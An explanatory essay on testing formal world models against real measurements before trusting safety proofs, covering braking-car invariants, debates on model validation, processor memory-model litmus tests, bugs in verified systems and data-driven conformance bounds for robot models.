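# Testing formal world models against observed reality before their safety proofs are trusted

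## What a safety proof about a model says about the world

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings behave, precise enough to prove things about. For a car, it might be two equations, for speed and position, and the rule the software uses to choose between braking and driving on. Engineers prove statements about such models where a failure could kill someone. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railways and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X among the applications. A proof is attractive because it covers every run of the model, including runs no tester would have thought to try. It covers the real machine only as far as the machine and its surroundings behave as the model describes, which engineers have to check by measurement.

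### A car that provably stops

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety guarantees for advanced AI systems and divides a guarantee into three parts. The world model describes mathematically what the system's actions lead to. The safety specification defines, also mathematically, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The result is a proved statement, or a proved bound on a probability, that holds if the world model is right.

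For example, suppose a car is moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. In the world model, the car slows at a rate of at least b when the software brakes and keeps the same speed when it does not. The software decides whether to brake every τ seconds. The specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle while still moving. A car slowing at rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so the software drives on for another τ seconds only if v² ≤ 2b(d − vτ), which means the car will still have room to stop afterwards. Otherwise it brakes.

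The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can break. Here the invariant is v² ≤ 2bd, which means the car has room to stop. The proof assumes that this holds when the software takes over, then shows that each cycle preserves it. Driving on preserves it because the software has just checked that it would, and braking preserves it because each metre travelled reduces 2bd by 2b and v² by at least 2b. The invariant implies the specification because v must be 0 when d = 0.

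*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) gives a fuller proof of the same kind, done in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with physical motion. The invariant is that the car keeps at least the minimum distance at which maximal braking is still enough. The proof leaves the physical limits as symbols, so it covers infinitely many designs. The paper also notes that no controller can guarantee safety from a starting point that already violates the constraint.

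For a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with b = 8 metres per second squared and a decision every tenth of a second, the stopping distance is 25 metres, and the software starts braking 25 to 27 metres from the obstacle. If the road is icy and the brakes deliver only 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 200 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 67 km/h. The proof is still correct, but the theorem has the form "if the brakes deliver at least 8 metres per second squared, then the car stops in time", and the ice makes the condition false.

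KeYmaera X can prove a theorem about a bouncing ball, but Platzer points out that renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and running the proof again doesn't make any car safer. He separates two things an engineer has to show. The first is that the model was built right, meaning that its controller works inside it, and this is verified by proof. The second is that it is the right model, meaning that it covers the real behaviour, and this is validated by testing the model against observations of the real system. Verifying the car model takes a page of algebra and is then finished, but validating it takes track tests with worn brake pads, wet leaves and a full boot, and it is much harder to say when those tests are finished.

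### What counts as evidence against a model

The rule that the brakes deliver "at least b" allows any braking rate from b upwards and assigns no probabilities to those rates. A model built from such rules is called nondeterministic. Modellers use nondeterminism where they cannot predict what will happen. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), for instance, a moving obstacle may or may not slow down as the robot approaches, and its acceleration may take any value. The proof must then hold for every behaviour the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, since an accurate and readable model of a person seems out of reach.

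A stochastic model, by contrast, gives probabilities for what may happen, such as a one in a hundred chance that a stop's deceleration falls below 8 metres per second squared. It can usually be used to prove only that an event's probability stays below some figure, whereas a nondeterministic model can be used to prove that the event never happens.

A single stop measured at 7.5 refutes the claim that the brakes always deliver at least 8, provided the instrument was working. A thousand stops at 9 do not prove the claim, though they support it somewhat if the testers sought conditions where braking might be weaker. A falsification test is one built to find an observation that the model rules out or makes very unlikely. A nondeterministic model can easily be protected from such tests by lowering b, the assumed minimum braking, until no measurement falls below it, but this makes the model less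 useful. At b = 1, the measurements on ice no longer refute the model, but a car at 72 km/h must start braking 200 metres before every obstacle, and at b = 0 nothing useful can be proved about a moving car.

The stochastic model allows for weak stops, so no single one can refute it, but a large number of them is evidence against it. If the true rate is one in a hundred and the stops are independent, a run of a hundred stops will contain three or more weak ones about 8% of the time, five or more about 0.3% of the time, and ten or more about once in 13 million runs. A reasonable person would reject the model after some number of weak stops, but the mathematics does not determine that number. The model also assumes that stops are independent. Weak stops tend to cluster on cold mornings, so ten in one January week are poor evidence about the brakes in July.

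### Ways of being wrong

A world model can fail in several ways, and the remedies differ:

- A parameter is wrong: the model has b = 8, and worn pads deliver 6.
- The form is wrong: the model has a constant braking rate, while real brakes fade as they heat up.
- A variable is missing: nothing in the model stands for the road surface.
- The probabilities are wrong: the model gives weak stops a chance of one in a hundred, and in winter they make up one in ten.
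- Someone uses the model outside its tested range, the set of conditions in which anyone has compared it with data: all the brake tests took place on dry roads, and the car is driving in sleet.

A model with the wrong form or a missing variable has some error even when every parameter has its true value. This error is called the structural discrepancy, and tuning the parameters can't remove it. In practice, the categories overlap. An engineer could treat the crash on ice as a wrong parameter and reset b, as a missing variable and add friction, or as use outside the tested range and keep the car off ice.

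Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how model error weakens a guarantee. If there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved over those steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The car's software takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so even an ε of one in a million lowers the guaranteed probability for an hour's drive to about 96%. Any value for ε has to come from validation, because the proof does not supply one.

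### Whether anyone can show a model to be true

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. Their concern was models of groundwater and rock chemistry, of the kind that officials were using to judge whether a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe. By "verify" they meant establishing that a model is true, which takes more than proving statements within it. They accepted that the purely mathematical parts of a model can be proved, because those parts form a closed system.

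A model of a natural system is never closed. Its inputs are incompletely known, it averages over detail too fine to represent, and the data used to test it rest on assumptions of their own. When a prediction fails, something is wrong, but the fault may lie in one of these auxiliary assumptions rather than the main idea. A successful prediction is in one respect less informative, because more than one model can produce the same output and two errors can cancel. A brake model that overstates both the car's weight and its braking force by a fifth will correctly predict the unloaded car's stopping distance. Once the car is loaded, the model will predict stronger braking than the car can deliver. Concluding from a successful prediction that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a correct model implies that the car stops in 25 metres, and the car does, the model may still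 be wrong. Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions can confirm a model, and that they do so more strongly the more numerous and varied they are, but confirmation is always partial.

Oreskes and colleagues were equally critical of a common practice among hydrologists, who split their data in two, calibrate the model on one half by adjusting its parameters until its output fits, and check it on the other half. The check typically fails and the modellers adjust the parameters again, so the supposed test becomes more calibration. They cite a review of five studies in which researchers compared a model's forecast with what later happened, and none of the five models had predicted the future accurately. Typically, the underlying picture of the system was mistaken or conditions changed in a way the modellers had not foreseen. Several models had been fitted to records too short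 to show the range of natural conditions.

The logical part of this argument is sound, but Oreskes and colleagues extend it to every general statement about the natural world, so it applies equally to a guess and to a brake model backed by decades of test data. The five failed forecasts are more informative, though they are few and come from a field with sparse data. The dispute also spread beyond geology to ecology, where Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists and modellers variously described validation as essential, as impossible, and as possible only in the sense of showing that a model is invalid.

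### Good enough for what

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) shares the worry about overconfidence, but in *Model Evaluation* she proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether the evidence confirms it. Most scientific models contain simplifications that their builders know to be false, so asking whether they are confirmed is odd. Asking this can also do harm, because people who think a model has been confirmed in general will trust it where its simplifications matter. In one sense, a model is adequate if using it on a given occasion achieves the purpose. In a more demanding sense, success must be very likely whenever a certain kind of user applies the model by a certain method in a certain range of circumstances. A safety proof needs the demanding sense, since one safe journey is little evidence that others will be safe.

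A false model can be adequate for proving a particular theorem. Platzer's bouncing ball illustrates this, although he uses it for something else. The ball in his model loses no speed when it bounces, which is false of every real ball, and he calls it a bad model for that reason. But he proves only that a ball dropped from rest never rises above its starting height. This is also true of real balls, because losing speed keeps them lower. The model would still be useless for predicting the height of the tenth bounce. Climate scientists also judge models by their use. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some models less weight or none when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables.

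Parker says that a model's adequacy should be tested, where possible, by checking a sample of the relevant uses. The strength of the evidence then depends on the size of the sample and on whether it is random or contains mostly easy cases. Such a test is often impractical for disasters. Testing a model of drifting radioactive material this way would mean waiting for a reactor to leak. Modellers can compare the model with the spread of other substances in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good match is only weak evidence. Parker responds to the objection that adequacy will often stay unknown by suggesting that modellers can try an easier purpose, such as showing what is possible instead of predicting what will happen. Moving from a point prediction to a nondeterministic model is a similar change of purpose and is often wise.

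The reply still needs a good deal of support. Oreskes and colleagues had already objected, in their notes, that a model can be "adequate" for complying with a regulation without the regulation being adequate, and that people are tempted to change the target when a model misses it. Parker herself observes that evaluators commonly collect favourable answers to a list of questions without explaining why those answers together are enough. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, adds, from a case in microbiome research, that adequacy can stop working as a test when the people who produce the data are not the people who use them. This may well apply to someone proving theorems from a supplier's brake figures.

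For a safety proof the purpose is at least easy to state. The model must leave out no dangerous behaviour that the real system can show anywhere in its operating regime, the full set of conditions in which people will use it; or, if the guarantee is a probability, the model must not understate the danger there. Stating this does not show that any model achieves it. Someone has to say how the tests sampled the operating regime, and what justifies trusting the model in the conditions they missed. The cases that follow each bear on one piece of that:

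- Processor memory models: can testers catch a real chip doing something that a nondeterministic model forbids?
- Robot motion models: how far must engineers widen a model before it contains every measured behaviour, and what can they still prove from it?
- The 1996 blackout: what was wrong with a grid model that predicted stability?
- Weather forecasts: do events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time?
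- Aircraft encounter models: how far does a computed safety figure depend on the encounters that the modellers chose to simulate?
- The Columbia debris model: what happens when engineers rely on a model outside its tested range?
- Driving simulators and learned video models: do results in simulation carry over to real trials?
- Run-time checks: can a machine detect, while operating, that its model has stopped fitting?
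- The diabetes simulator: what evidence was enough for a model to take the place of animal trials?

The next question is how much evidence a claim of one failure in a billion would need, and whether the builders of guaranteed-safe AI could ever collect it.

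## Processor memory models tested on real chips

Most computers have processors with several cores, which run programs at the same time and share memory. Proofs about software that uses more than one core depend on what a core may read after another core has written. Under the simplest assumption, sequential consistency, the reads and writes of all the cores take effect one at a time, in an order that preserves the order of operations in each core's program. Modern processors do not behave this way, although most work on verification has assumed that they do. Proofs therefore need a memory model, a precise statement of which values each read may return. The models discussed here are nondeterministic, and researchers can test them far more easily than models of brakes, because a chip can repeat an experiment hundreds of millions of times.

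### Two cores that both read zero

The standard example uses two memory locations, x and y, which both start at 0. Core 0 writes 1 to x and then reads y. Core 1 writes 1 to y and then reads x. If the operations take effect one at a time, at least one core must read 1. Suppose core 0 reads 0. Its read must then come before core 1's write to y. Core 0 has already written 1 to x by then, and core 1 reads x only after writing to y, so core 1 must read 1.

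On Intel and AMD processors, both can read 0. Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues, in *x86-TSO*, explain this by the store buffer, a queue in which each core keeps its writes until they reach memory, so that it does not have to wait for them:

1. Core 0 puts "x = 1" in its buffer.
2. Core 1 puts "y = 1" in its buffer.
3. Core 0 reads y from memory and gets 0.
4. Core 1 reads x from memory and gets 0.
5. Both buffers empty into memory.

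Suppose x = 1 means "core 0 is changing the account balance", y = 1 means the same for core 1, and each core goes ahead only if it reads 0. Under sequential consistency, it is easy to prove that the two cores never change the balance at the same time, but on a real chip they occasionally do. A programmer can prevent this by putting a barrier between the write and the read. A barrier is an instruction that makes the core wait until its buffer is empty, which takes time. In 1999, Linux developers exchanged 119 messages about a proposal to speed up the code that releases a lock by removing one such slow operation. They had no precise model from which to prove the answer, and according to Sewell and colleagues, only a contribution from Intel staff seems to have settled the matter.

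### A model built from the manuals

Chip makers tell programmers what to rely on in manuals, whose prose is deliberately loose so that it also covers future chips. In August 2007, Intel published eight principles and ten example programs, and AMD published something similar. One of Intel's principles was that memory ordering "obeys causality", a term that the document did not define. Researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere turned these texts into a formal model, x86-CC, published in 2009, but it forbade something that real processors do. Owens, Sarkar and Sewell, in *A Better x86 Memory Model*, credit the program that exposed the conflict to Paul Loewenstein. It is known as n6, and x and y again start at 0:

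| Core 0 | Core 1 |
|---|---|
| write 1 to x | write 2 to y |
| read x | write 2 to x |
| read y | |

In the disputed outcome, core 0 reads 1 from x and 0 from y, and x holds 1 at the end. Intel's principles seem to exclude this. Since x ends at 1, core 1's write to x came before core 0's. Core 1 had written to y earlier still, and core 0 reads y only after its own write to x, so it should get 2. An Intel Core 2 Duo nevertheless produces the outcome, and store buffers explain how:

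| Step | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|
| Core 1 puts "y = 2" in its buffer | x = 0, y = 0 |
| Core 0 puts "x = 1" in its buffer | x = 0, y = 0 |
| Core 0 reads x = 1 from its own buffer and y = 0 from memory | x = 0, y = 0 |
| Core 1 puts "x = 2" in its buffer, then empties the buffer | x = 2, y = 2 |
| Core 0 empties its buffer | x = 1, y = 2 |

Core 0 had read its own write before that write reached memory, which the principles did not allow. The x86-CC model was also too permissive. It allowed two cores to see two unrelated writes in opposite orders, which the researchers had never observed on real chips. Some Java implementations appear to rely on this not happening.

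Owens and colleagues gave up on formalising the principles and built a new model, x86-TSO, to agree with the published examples, the observed behaviour of chips and what they knew of the makers' intentions. In this model, each core holds its writes in a buffer that empties oldest first. A read returns the core's own newest buffered write to that location, if there is one, and otherwise the value in memory. A buffered write may reach memory at any time, except while another core holds a global lock that certain instructions take. Sewell and colleagues used these rules to explain why the faster Linux lock is safe. The buffer empties in order, so everything a core wrote while holding the Linux lock reaches memory before the write that releases it.

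The researchers designed x86-TSO to allow n6, so evidence for the model has to come from other programs.

### Running small programs billions of times

Programs like n6 are called litmus tests. *Weak Memory Model Formalisms*, a 2025 survey, describes them as small programs for testing whether a given final state is reachable under a memory model. In the message-passing test, for example, one core writes some data and then sets a flag, while another core reads the flag and then the data. Under the models for Arm and RISC-V processors, the second core can find the flag set and still read the old data. The x86 model doesn't allow this.

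Testers rarely write these programs by hand. A model forbids an outcome when it would require a circular order of events, in which a comes before b, b before c, and c before a. Software can therefore generate tests by assembling such circles from the model's ordering rules. A second program computes every outcome the model allows, and a third runs the test repeatedly on a chip, synchronising the cores and varying the use of memory to provoke rare outcomes. The testers then compare the observed outcomes with the allowed ones. They have less control over the search than engineers who look for failures in a simulator, because they cannot see or set the contents of a chip's buffers.

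Alglave, Maranget and Tautschnig (2013), in *Herding cats*, did this for three generations of IBM's Power processors and for nine systems with ARM-type processors, from Nvidia, Qualcomm, Apple and Samsung:

| | Power | ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 8,117 | 9,761 |
| Forbidden by the model but seen on a chip | 0 | 1,500 |
| Allowed by the model but never seen | 1,182 | 1,820 |

The zero for Power is an improvement, because an earlier model, which other researchers had developed with an IBM designer and tested extensively, turned out to forbid several outcomes that Power chips produce. But the zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alglave and colleagues developed their model alongside the experiments, much as the hydrologists whom Oreskes and colleagues criticised kept adjusting their models after each failed check.

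Alglave and colleagues had reused the Power model for ARM, and the 1,500 conflicts had several causes. One was a chip fault that let a core reading the same location twice get a newer value first and an older value second. This happened in about 10 million of 95 billion runs of the simplest test, and every ARM system they tested showed the problem. ARM acknowledged it as a bug in its Cortex-A9 design. In other cases the model was too strict. It forbade a core from finalising certain reads early, which the designers they consulted wanted to allow. Removing one ordering rule from the model fixed this.

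With that rule gone and the acknowledged bug set aside, 31 tests still conflicted with the model. Alglave and colleagues believed that these were further chip bugs, but ARM had not yet confirmed it. One of the outcomes appeared in only 9 out of 17 billion runs. They could have widened the model again to allow everything they had seen, just as an engineer can protect a brake model by assuming ever weaker brakes. For some of the outcomes, though, this would have meant giving up an ordering that C++ compilers depend on.

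A memory model is partly a specification, so when a chip departs from it, the chipmaker can decide that the chip is wrong and repair the next one. Modellers of roads or weather do not have this option. Even when the chip is at fault, a proof based on the ARM model does not protect software running on a chip with the bug.

It can also be unclear whether a conflict comes from the model or from something between the test and the chip, such as the compiler. *jMT* (2026), which tests memory models for the Java language, compiled its litmus tests for x86 with the researchers' own compiler and looked for outcomes that each model forbids. One outcome that a model called JAM21 forbids also appeared with OpenJDK 24, a widely used version of Java, in about one in 18,000 executions. This makes it unlikely that the researchers' compiler caused the conflict, but does not by itself rule out a fault in OpenJDK's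 compiler.

### What an unseen outcome shows

If a memory model allows every outcome a chip can produce, any property proved for all of the model's outcomes also holds on the chip. This is an example of conformance, a relation between a model and a real system that lets proved properties carry over to the system. One correctly recorded outcome that the model forbids, from a chip without defects, is enough to show that the relation does not hold.

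An allowed outcome that never appears shows much less about the model. The model may be looser than it needs to be, the chip maker may permit the behaviour without having built it yet, or the tests may not have put the chip into the right internal state. IBM's designers permit one pattern of reordering that no Power chip in the experiments showed. x86-TSO allows one outcome that Sewell and colleagues saw only 4 times in 3.2 billion runs, and only on a machine with four processors. If they had tested only smaller machines, they might have concluded that the outcome was impossible.

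It is also safer for a model to allow too many outcomes than to forbid too many. A proof that covers outcomes the chip never produces still holds for the chip, although programmers may have to add barriers they do not need. If the model forbids an outcome the chip can produce, a proof based on it can be worthless, and the evidence that a model avoids this mistake is that nobody has yet seen a chip produce an outcome it forbids.

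Apple's processors can run each thread (a separate sequence of instructions) under either Arm's memory model or one like x86's, but Apple has not specified what happens when threads of both kinds share memory. In *Do Apple M-Series Processors Enforce the Compound Memory Model?*, Nagarajan (2026) proposed that each thread keeps the ordering rules of its own model, and derived 936 litmus tests from those rules. He ran each test 600 million times on each of two machines, an M1 and an M2, for about 560 billion runs per machine, and saw no outcome that the rules forbid.

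Nagarajan also noticed some orderings that the chips seemed always to keep, although no model required them. One, which concerns instructions that read and write a location in a single step, held through all 600 million runs of its test, but both machines broke it when he ran the test about 40 times longer. An outcome that occurs on average once in 600 million independent runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of 600 million runs. Three other unrequired orderings held through the longer runs, and Nagarajan sensibly describes them as facts about two machines, not as guarantees from Apple.

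Nagarajan's results also conflict with an earlier report, and the conflict is unresolved. Around 2024, another tester reported forbidden outcomes in two message-passing tests that mixed the two kinds of thread on an M1. Nagarajan repeated both tests and did not see those outcomes. They did appear when he removed the barrier from each test, so his set-up could detect reordering. But the earlier tester used macOS and an unofficial extension to switch modes, while Nagarajan used Linux and a different switching method. If the earlier report is right, the outcomes may depend on something in that set-up that the model does not describe.

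### Bugs in verified systems

A proof about software depends on other assumptions besides a correct memory model. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several computers. Each system has machine-checked proofs that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

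Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. The proofs relied on some false assumptions about how this layer would behave. Verdi's developers assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but it can return only part of one, which crashed the server. Verdi also cleared its old saved copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between could lose data. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. When an old update arrived a second time, a server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. Nine of the eleven bugs made servers crash or hang.

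Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could cause incorrect programs to pass. The remaining two were in specifications. In IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that stops the server from carrying out a repeated request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew of the gap and that their definition of consistency did not include this property.

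Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree. Such bugs are common in mature systems without proofs, so the proofs had helped considerably. The sample is small and consists of research prototypes, but the bugs they did find lay in the few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts meet. They therefore built a tool that tests the proofs' assumptions directly by duplicating and reordering packets, interrupting disk writes and returning errors. It can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Like litmus tests, these are falsification tests, and they are possible because someone had identified the proofs' assumptions.

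### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, security researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, which between them affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. Both exploit the way a processor executes instructions before checking whether they should run.

In one form of Spectre, a program checks that a number falls within the bounds of a table before it reads the entry at that position. While the check is waiting for data, the processor predicts that the number will pass and continues. If an attacker supplied a number that points outside the table, the processor may read a byte of a password. The program's next instruction uses that byte to select which of 256 other locations to read. Once the check fails, the processor discards these results, leaving the registers and memory as they would have been without the prediction. But the selected location is now in the cache, a small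 store of recently used data that is faster to read than main memory. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 locations, and the fastest one reveals the byte. Meltdown uses a similar trace in the cache to read memory that belongs to the operating system.

The x86-TSO model represents registers, memory, store buffers and a lock, but no cache or clock. A litmus test records the final values in registers and memory, which are the same whichever location is in the cache. A chip could therefore pass every litmus test of the model, over any number of runs, and still leak a password through Spectre. Sewell and colleagues noted this limit in 2010, when they wrote that the chip's other internal machinery was invisible to programmers except through its effect on performance. Spectre does not affect a proof that a lock works, because that proof concerns only the values in memory, but a proof that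 a program keeps a secret would not hold on the chip, because the secret escapes through the state of the cache. No change to the model's ordering rules could remove this structural discrepancy.

Adding a clock would not capture every such attack either. *Memory DisOrder* (2026) describes a way to spy on other programs without a timer, by observing how reads and writes are reordered. Memory models already allow these reorderings, but they do not describe how often they happen or what makes them more frequent.

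## Robot motion models widened to contain every measured behaviour

A litmus test leaves whole numbers in memory, so a memory model can list every outcome a chip may produce. A robot arm's position varies continuously, and no equation predicts it exactly. Engineers usually choose a model's parameters to make its average error small, but a safety proof needs a limit on the error in every run. Suppose a model predicts that the tip of an arm will pass 5 millimetres from a glass screen. If its error averages 1 millimetre but occasionally reaches 8 millimetres towards the screen, engineers can prove in the model that the arm never touches the glass, even though the real arm will sometimes hit it.

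A model can also have a small average error and still be useless for proof. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) searched for equations to describe four simulated systems using genetic programming, which recombines and mutates the formulas that fit best. When the search minimised only the squared error, it failed on about 30% of the data sets, giving either no usable model or one whose predicted ranges were over a hundred times too large by their measure. A formula might, for example, divide by a quantity that comes close to zero only for rare inputs. The training data may not include those inputs, but a proof has to consider them, and the range of predicted outputs then becomes very large. When the search also penalised large ranges, it failed on about 0.1% of the data sets.

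The usual remedy is to keep a simple nominal model, which gives one best prediction, and add uncertainty sets, the ranges within which the starting position, inputs and disturbances may vary. Engineers widen these ranges until the resulting nondeterministic model contains every measurement. The ranges then cover errors from wrong parameters, missing variables and sensor noise, while the equations keep their physical meaning.

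### Three ways for a model to contain a system

A system's outputs are the quantities that engineers measure, such as the angle of a joint. Its state is everything that determines what it does next, such as the angle and the speed of rotation. For a given start and a given series of commands, the reachable set at each moment contains every output the system could have at that moment. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, describe three conformance relations, listed here from weakest to strongest:

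| Relation | What the model must contain | Proofs that carry over to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every output the system can have, at each moment separately | An output never occurs: the arm's tip never enters a forbidden zone |
| Trace conformance | Every whole sequence of outputs the system can produce | Also statements that link different moments: once past this point, the arm stops within a second |
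| Simulation conformance | Every sequence of states together with its outputs | Also statements about the state: a joint never turns too fast, even if only its angle is an output |

A pendulum hanging at rest shows the difference between the first two. In an example from Lützow and colleagues, a single disturbance moves it to an angle of either a or −a just before the first reading. In the model's time steps, gravity has not yet moved it back by the second reading, so the two readings are always equal. The reachable set at each reading is {−a, a}. Choosing one value from each set gives four sequences, but the pendulum cannot produce a then −a, or −a then a.

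Reachset conformance therefore cannot support a proof about sequences. A faulty model in which the pendulum always jumps to the other side between the readings also has the reachable sets {−a, a}, so it is reachset-conformant for these two readings. A proof in this model that the angle never exceeds a holds for the real pendulum, but a proof that the pendulum always changes sides does not.

The weakest conformance relation is usually enough for collision avoidance, because a collision depends on where things are at one moment. It also allows simpler models. Simulation conformance requires the most data, because engineers must measure the whole state. Each relation covers everything the system could ever do, but Lützow and Althoff point out that engineers can check conformance only for the runs they have measured.

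### Finding the smallest sets that contain the data

To build such models from data, Lützow and colleagues developed a method called ConfID. An engineer supplies the nominal equations, the measured runs, the relation to establish and a list of places where uncertainty may enter. For the pendulum there are five places: the initial angle, the initial speed, the motor's torque, a disturbance to the angle and the sensor noise. Each has a scaling factor, which sets how far that quantity may deviate from its expected value. ConfID then chooses the scaling factors:

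1. It runs the nominal model for each test and records the gaps, d, between the predicted and measured outputs.
2. It approximates the equations by straight lines around the predicted path. This gives a matrix, M, which describes how far a small deviation at each step shifts the later outputs.
3. For each run, it requires deviations β that explain the gaps, so that d = Mβ, with no deviation larger than its scaling factor α allows.
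4. Among all scaling factors that meet this requirement for every run, it picks those with the smallest weighted sum. The weights are larger for deviations that widen the reachable sets more.
5. It widens the sets a little further to make up for the error of the straight-line approximation.

The third and fourth steps form a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The conformance relations differ only in the program's constraints. Under reachset conformance, a different set of deviations can account for each moment of a run. Under trace conformance, a single set must account for the whole run. Under simulation conformance, the calculation restarts from the measured state at every step, and the deviations must account for the next state and the output together.

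### What 300 test runs can support

A model that contains every measured run may not contain the next one. In the simplest case, the model has a single scaling factor, r, which is how far the arm's tip may stray from its predicted path. Suppose engineers carry out 300 independent test runs under conditions drawn from the same distribution, and record the largest deviation in each. The smallest r that contains all the runs is the largest of these 300 deviations, say 8 millimetres.

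If a new run is drawn in the same way, each of the 301 runs is equally likely to have the largest deviation, so the new run exceeds 8 millimetres with a probability of at most 1/301, or about 0.33%. This is an average over all the sets of 300 runs the engineers might have drawn, and their set may have been unusually mild. To allow for this, they can use the deviation that exactly 1% of all possible runs exceed. The chosen r is below that deviation only if all 300 test runs stayed below it, which has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that their model contains at least 99% of future runs, but only 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%, confident that it contains at least 99.9%. Statisticians call the bound distribution-free because it assumes nothing about how the deviations are distributed.

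Taking the largest deviation is a special case of split conformal prediction, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains for engineers. The engineers build the model from one part of the data and measure its errors on the other part, the calibration set. They sort the K calibration errors from smallest to largest. If they accept a failure probability of δ, they use the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the bound. With 300 errors and δ = 5%, this is the 286th smallest. A new error will fall within the bound with a probability of at least 95%, averaged over possible calibration sets. For a single calibration set, this probability varies around that figure, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points in this example.

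If the engineers ask for 99.9% instead, the formula requires the 301st error, but there are only 300, so the method returns an infinite bound, which is correct but useless. A finite bound would require at least 999 errors.

Scenario theory, which comes from research on optimisation, extends the argument to models with several scaling factors. In a typical problem with d scaling factors, at most d runs determine the solution, namely those at the edges of the sets, and removing any other run changes nothing. A new run can fall outside the sets only if it would have been one of the determining runs had the engineers included it. With n test runs, the probability of this is at most d/(n + 1). The confidence that the model contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of future runs is at least

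1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from n. For d = 1 this reduces to the calculation above. With five scaling factors and the same 300 runs, the average coverage is still at least 98.3%, but the guaranteed confidence in 99% coverage falls from 95% to 18%. Every additional place where the model may be uncertain therefore has a price in test runs. According to Lützow and colleagues, 500 runs of their pendulum with five factors support 95% coverage almost with certainty, and 98% coverage at the same confidence takes about 1,160.

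### Results in simulation and on an industrial robot

Lützow and colleagues tested these bounds on a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than the nominal model assumed. They built 2,400 models, each from 50 to 200 runs, and tried each on 1,000 new runs. Average coverage exceeded the guaranteed average in every setting. The bound with 99% confidence allows up to 1% of the models, or 24, to fall short of their stated coverage, and 5 did. The computer drew the new runs from the same distribution as the old ones, so the test confirms the mathematics in a case where its assumptions hold.

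The experiments also show how much the stronger relations enlarge the sets. For the pendulum and a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), the models built for reachset conformance could not reproduce any complete output sequence from the new runs, because the deviations that explained separate moments could not be combined into one run. Trace conformance fixed this with sets of almost the same size. Simulation conformance made the quadrotor's sets about 1.7 times as wide in each direction.

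The fifth step of the method mattered most for simulation conformance. When the team left it out and made the quadrotor's disturbances sixteen times larger, coverage of new runs fell from about 90% to 70%. With the step, coverage was about 96%, and the sets were 7% to 30% larger.

The team also compared ConfID with a version that uses split conformal calibration, which applied the linear program to most of the 200 runs and used the rest to rescale the result. Both produced sets of about the same size, but ConfID's coverage was steadier. For the quadrotor's reachable sets, ConfID guarantees at least 90% coverage with 86% confidence, compared with 72% for the split version. Over 50 repetitions, ConfID always reached 90% coverage, while the split version fell short in up to 12.

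Part of this gap comes from how the team split the data. They used the fewest calibration runs that matched ConfID's average coverage, which for the quadrotor was 12 out of 200. Using 100 calibration runs and taking the 93rd smallest error as the bound would give the same average coverage with about 79% confidence, but would leave fewer runs for shaping the sets. ConfID keeps an advantage because it uses every run for both calibration and shaping the sets. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) similarly extends conformal prediction to calibrate several parameters on all the data, instead of one threshold on part of it.

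The only real machine in these experiments was a KUKA industrial robot with six joints. Scaling every quantity separately would have required at least 24 factors, too many for 200 test runs, so the team grouped them into 7 for the two weaker relations. The resulting models reproduced about 98% of new output sequences, above the guaranteed average of 97%.

However, each test run was a half-second window from a recording, and the new windows came from the same 34 trajectories as the old ones. The result therefore provides little evidence about motions outside those trajectories or heavier loads. A filter had also removed fast vibrations from the recordings, so the guarantee applies to the filtered angles. Even for familiar motions, at 98% coverage the robot would leave its predicted sets in about 144 of the 7,200 half-second windows in an hour. Leaving the set does not by itself cause a collision,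 but a proof based on the model gives no protection during those windows.

### Runs that nobody draws at random

All these bounds require that future runs come from the same distribution as the test runs. Lützow and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold under changed operating conditions. They add that engineers may deliberately select demanding test runs, but the bound then describes runs selected that way, not ordinary operation.

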